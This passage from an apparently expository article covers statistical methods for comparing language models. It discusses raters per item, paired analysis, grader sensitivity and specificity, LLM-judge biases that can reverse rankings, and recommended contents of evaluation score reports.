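Two studies also differ on whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found on seven data sets that, for the same total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more repeatable results than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Its data had only three ratings per item, so it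 couldn't test large panels. For a benchmark with agreed right answers, the evidence favours more items. A benchmark meant to measure how well a model reflects divided opinion needs many raters per item, and enough items to represent the subject.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models should answer the same items and have the same graders, because hard items and strict graders then affect both. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 items, and an error-free grader marks them:

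| | B correct | B incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 730 | 70 |
| A incorrect | 40 | 160 |

A scores 80% and B 77%. If the evaluator treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of items, the 95% interval for A's lead is 3.0 ± 3.6 points, which includes zero. A *paired* analysis uses the difference on each item. Its variance is

*(c − d²) / n*

where c is the share of items on which the marks differ (here 11%), d the difference between the scores and n the number of items. The interval is now 3.0 ± 2.0 points, so the same data show that A is ahead.

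If the grader makes mistakes but has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the observed gap is on average the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (q₀ + q₁ − 1). The gap shrinks, but the order is still right on average if the grader is better than chance. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity turns the 3-point lead into 1.8 points. It also adds random error. If its mistakes on the two models' answers are independent, the marks will differ on about 27% of items instead of 11%, and the interval becomes 1.8 ± 3.2 points. The evaluator would need about 6,900 items to be as sure of A's lead as with 1,000 items and an error-free grader.

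*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that evaluators should choose judges by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy. In one of its examples, 8.3% of responses violate a safety rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, for an overall accuracy of 85%. A second catches 57% and clears 92%, for an accuracy of 90%. The first judge, though less accurate overall, preserves 61% of a true difference between models, compared with 49% for the second.

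### When a judge reverses the ranking

The cancellation fails if the judge treats the models differently. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both models and 20% of A's incorrect ones, but B writes in a confident style that makes the judge accept 40% of its incorrect answers. The observed rates are

*A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 76.0%*

*B: 0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.40 = 78.5%*

B now scores 2.5 points higher, although A is 3 points better. The ranking reverses when the judge accepts more than about 29% of B's incorrect answers. Neither pairing nor adding items removes this bias, and adding items makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Adding judges helps only if they don't share the preference.

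*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when models judged other models by comparing their answers with the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates for one agent can't in general be applied to another.

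Using two judges doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will notice a judging error. In the biology comparison from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a second judge, Gemma 4, put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 11.5 points, nearly the same error as Mistral Large's. Favouritism towards its own model family can't explain Gemma 4's result, because Gemma 3 belongs to that family.

Judges disagree less when asked which of two answers is better. In a small test with 11 systems and four judges, Anand found that the highest possible coefficient with one judge rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and one system won 25 points more often. A high coefficient also shows only that the judges rank systems alike, which they would do if they all liked the same style.

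### Recovering the ranking from judges alone

In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) used geometry to work out when LLM judges can rank models correctly without any expert marks. Their analysis assumes unlimited responses.

When responses are marked right or wrong, a judge's acceptance rate for a model lies between the judge's rates for incorrect and correct responses. The more often the model is correct, the closer it is to the rate for correct responses. Without expert marks, those two rates are unknown. If a judge accepts 60% of one model's responses and 52% of another's, the models are correct 50% and 37% of the time if the judge accepts 30% of incorrect responses and 90% of correct ones. They are correct 83% and 70% of the time if those rates are 10% and 70%. The first model ranks higher in both cases.

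The proof requires the judge to have the same error rates for every model and to be less likely to give the low mark to a correct response than to an incorrect one. One such judge is enough to recover the ranking. If judges are consistent except when marking their own answers, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models.

With three or more possible marks, even these conditions aren't enough. The line becomes a triangle with a corner for each true mark, and different triangles can fit the same data but rank the models differently. Suppose a judge gives 100 responses from each of two models 0, 1 or 2 points:

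| | Responses given 0, 1 and 2 | Average if the judge makes no mistakes | Average if it gives 0 to a third of the responses that deserve 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30, 20, 50 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Model B | 22, 40, 38 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

In the last column, A's true marks are 20, 30 and 50 and B's are 2, 60 and 38. The judge treats both models alike in both cases, but which model is better depends on an error rate that can't be determined from the judge's marks. Collecting more responses doesn't help, and adding more judges generally doesn't either. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judge's errors as probabilities and checking how the ranking changes as those assumptions vary. Models with very different marks may keep their order under any plausible assumption.

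For right-or-wrong marks, the assumption most likely to fail is that of equal error rates. If two judges rank two models in opposite orders by more than chance allows, at least one judge must violate the conditions. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed in this way about Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking on mathematics problems. Agreement between judges proves much less, as the biology example shows, so an important ranking still needs some expert marks for each model.

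### What a score report should contain

Readers can apply these checks only if the report gives them the data. Anand examined 227 papers that compared systems with an LLM judge. About 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of items, but only 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. For models A and B, a useful report could look like this, with a panel of three specialists setting the reference answers and an LLM judge marking the responses:

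| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Items and runs | 1,000 items, one answer from each model |
| Raters per item | Three specialists, working independently |
| Agreement before adjudication | All three agreed on 900 items and split two to one on 100; pairs agreed 93.3% of the time |
| Judge's errors on A's responses | Accepted 190 of 200 correct ones, rejected 45 of 50 incorrect ones |
| Judge's errors on B's responses | Accepted 182 of 192 correct ones, rejected 52 of 58 incorrect ones |
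| Disputed items | 100 |
| Judge's score on all items | A 80.0%, B 77.0% |
| Judge's score without disputed items | A 81.1%, B 80.6% |

Agreement has to be calculated from the ratings made before adjudication, because adjudication leaves each item with a single answer and hides the disagreement. Publishing each rater's marks with an anonymous identifier would also let others measure how lenient each rater is, which Pandita and colleagues say most public data sets don't allow.

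Studies should report the judge's error rates separately for each model, since a combined rate would hide a preference for one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also recommends an interval around each error rate. For example, if the judge's measured specificity for model A is 90% based on only 50 incorrect responses, the true value could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%.

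The last two rows can change how a reader sees the result. A leads by 3.0 points on all items but by only 0.6 points on the 900 undisputed ones, because A matched the adjudicated answer on 70 of the disputed items and B on 45. The evaluator should decide which items count as disputed before seeing any model's score, since choosing afterwards could favour either model.
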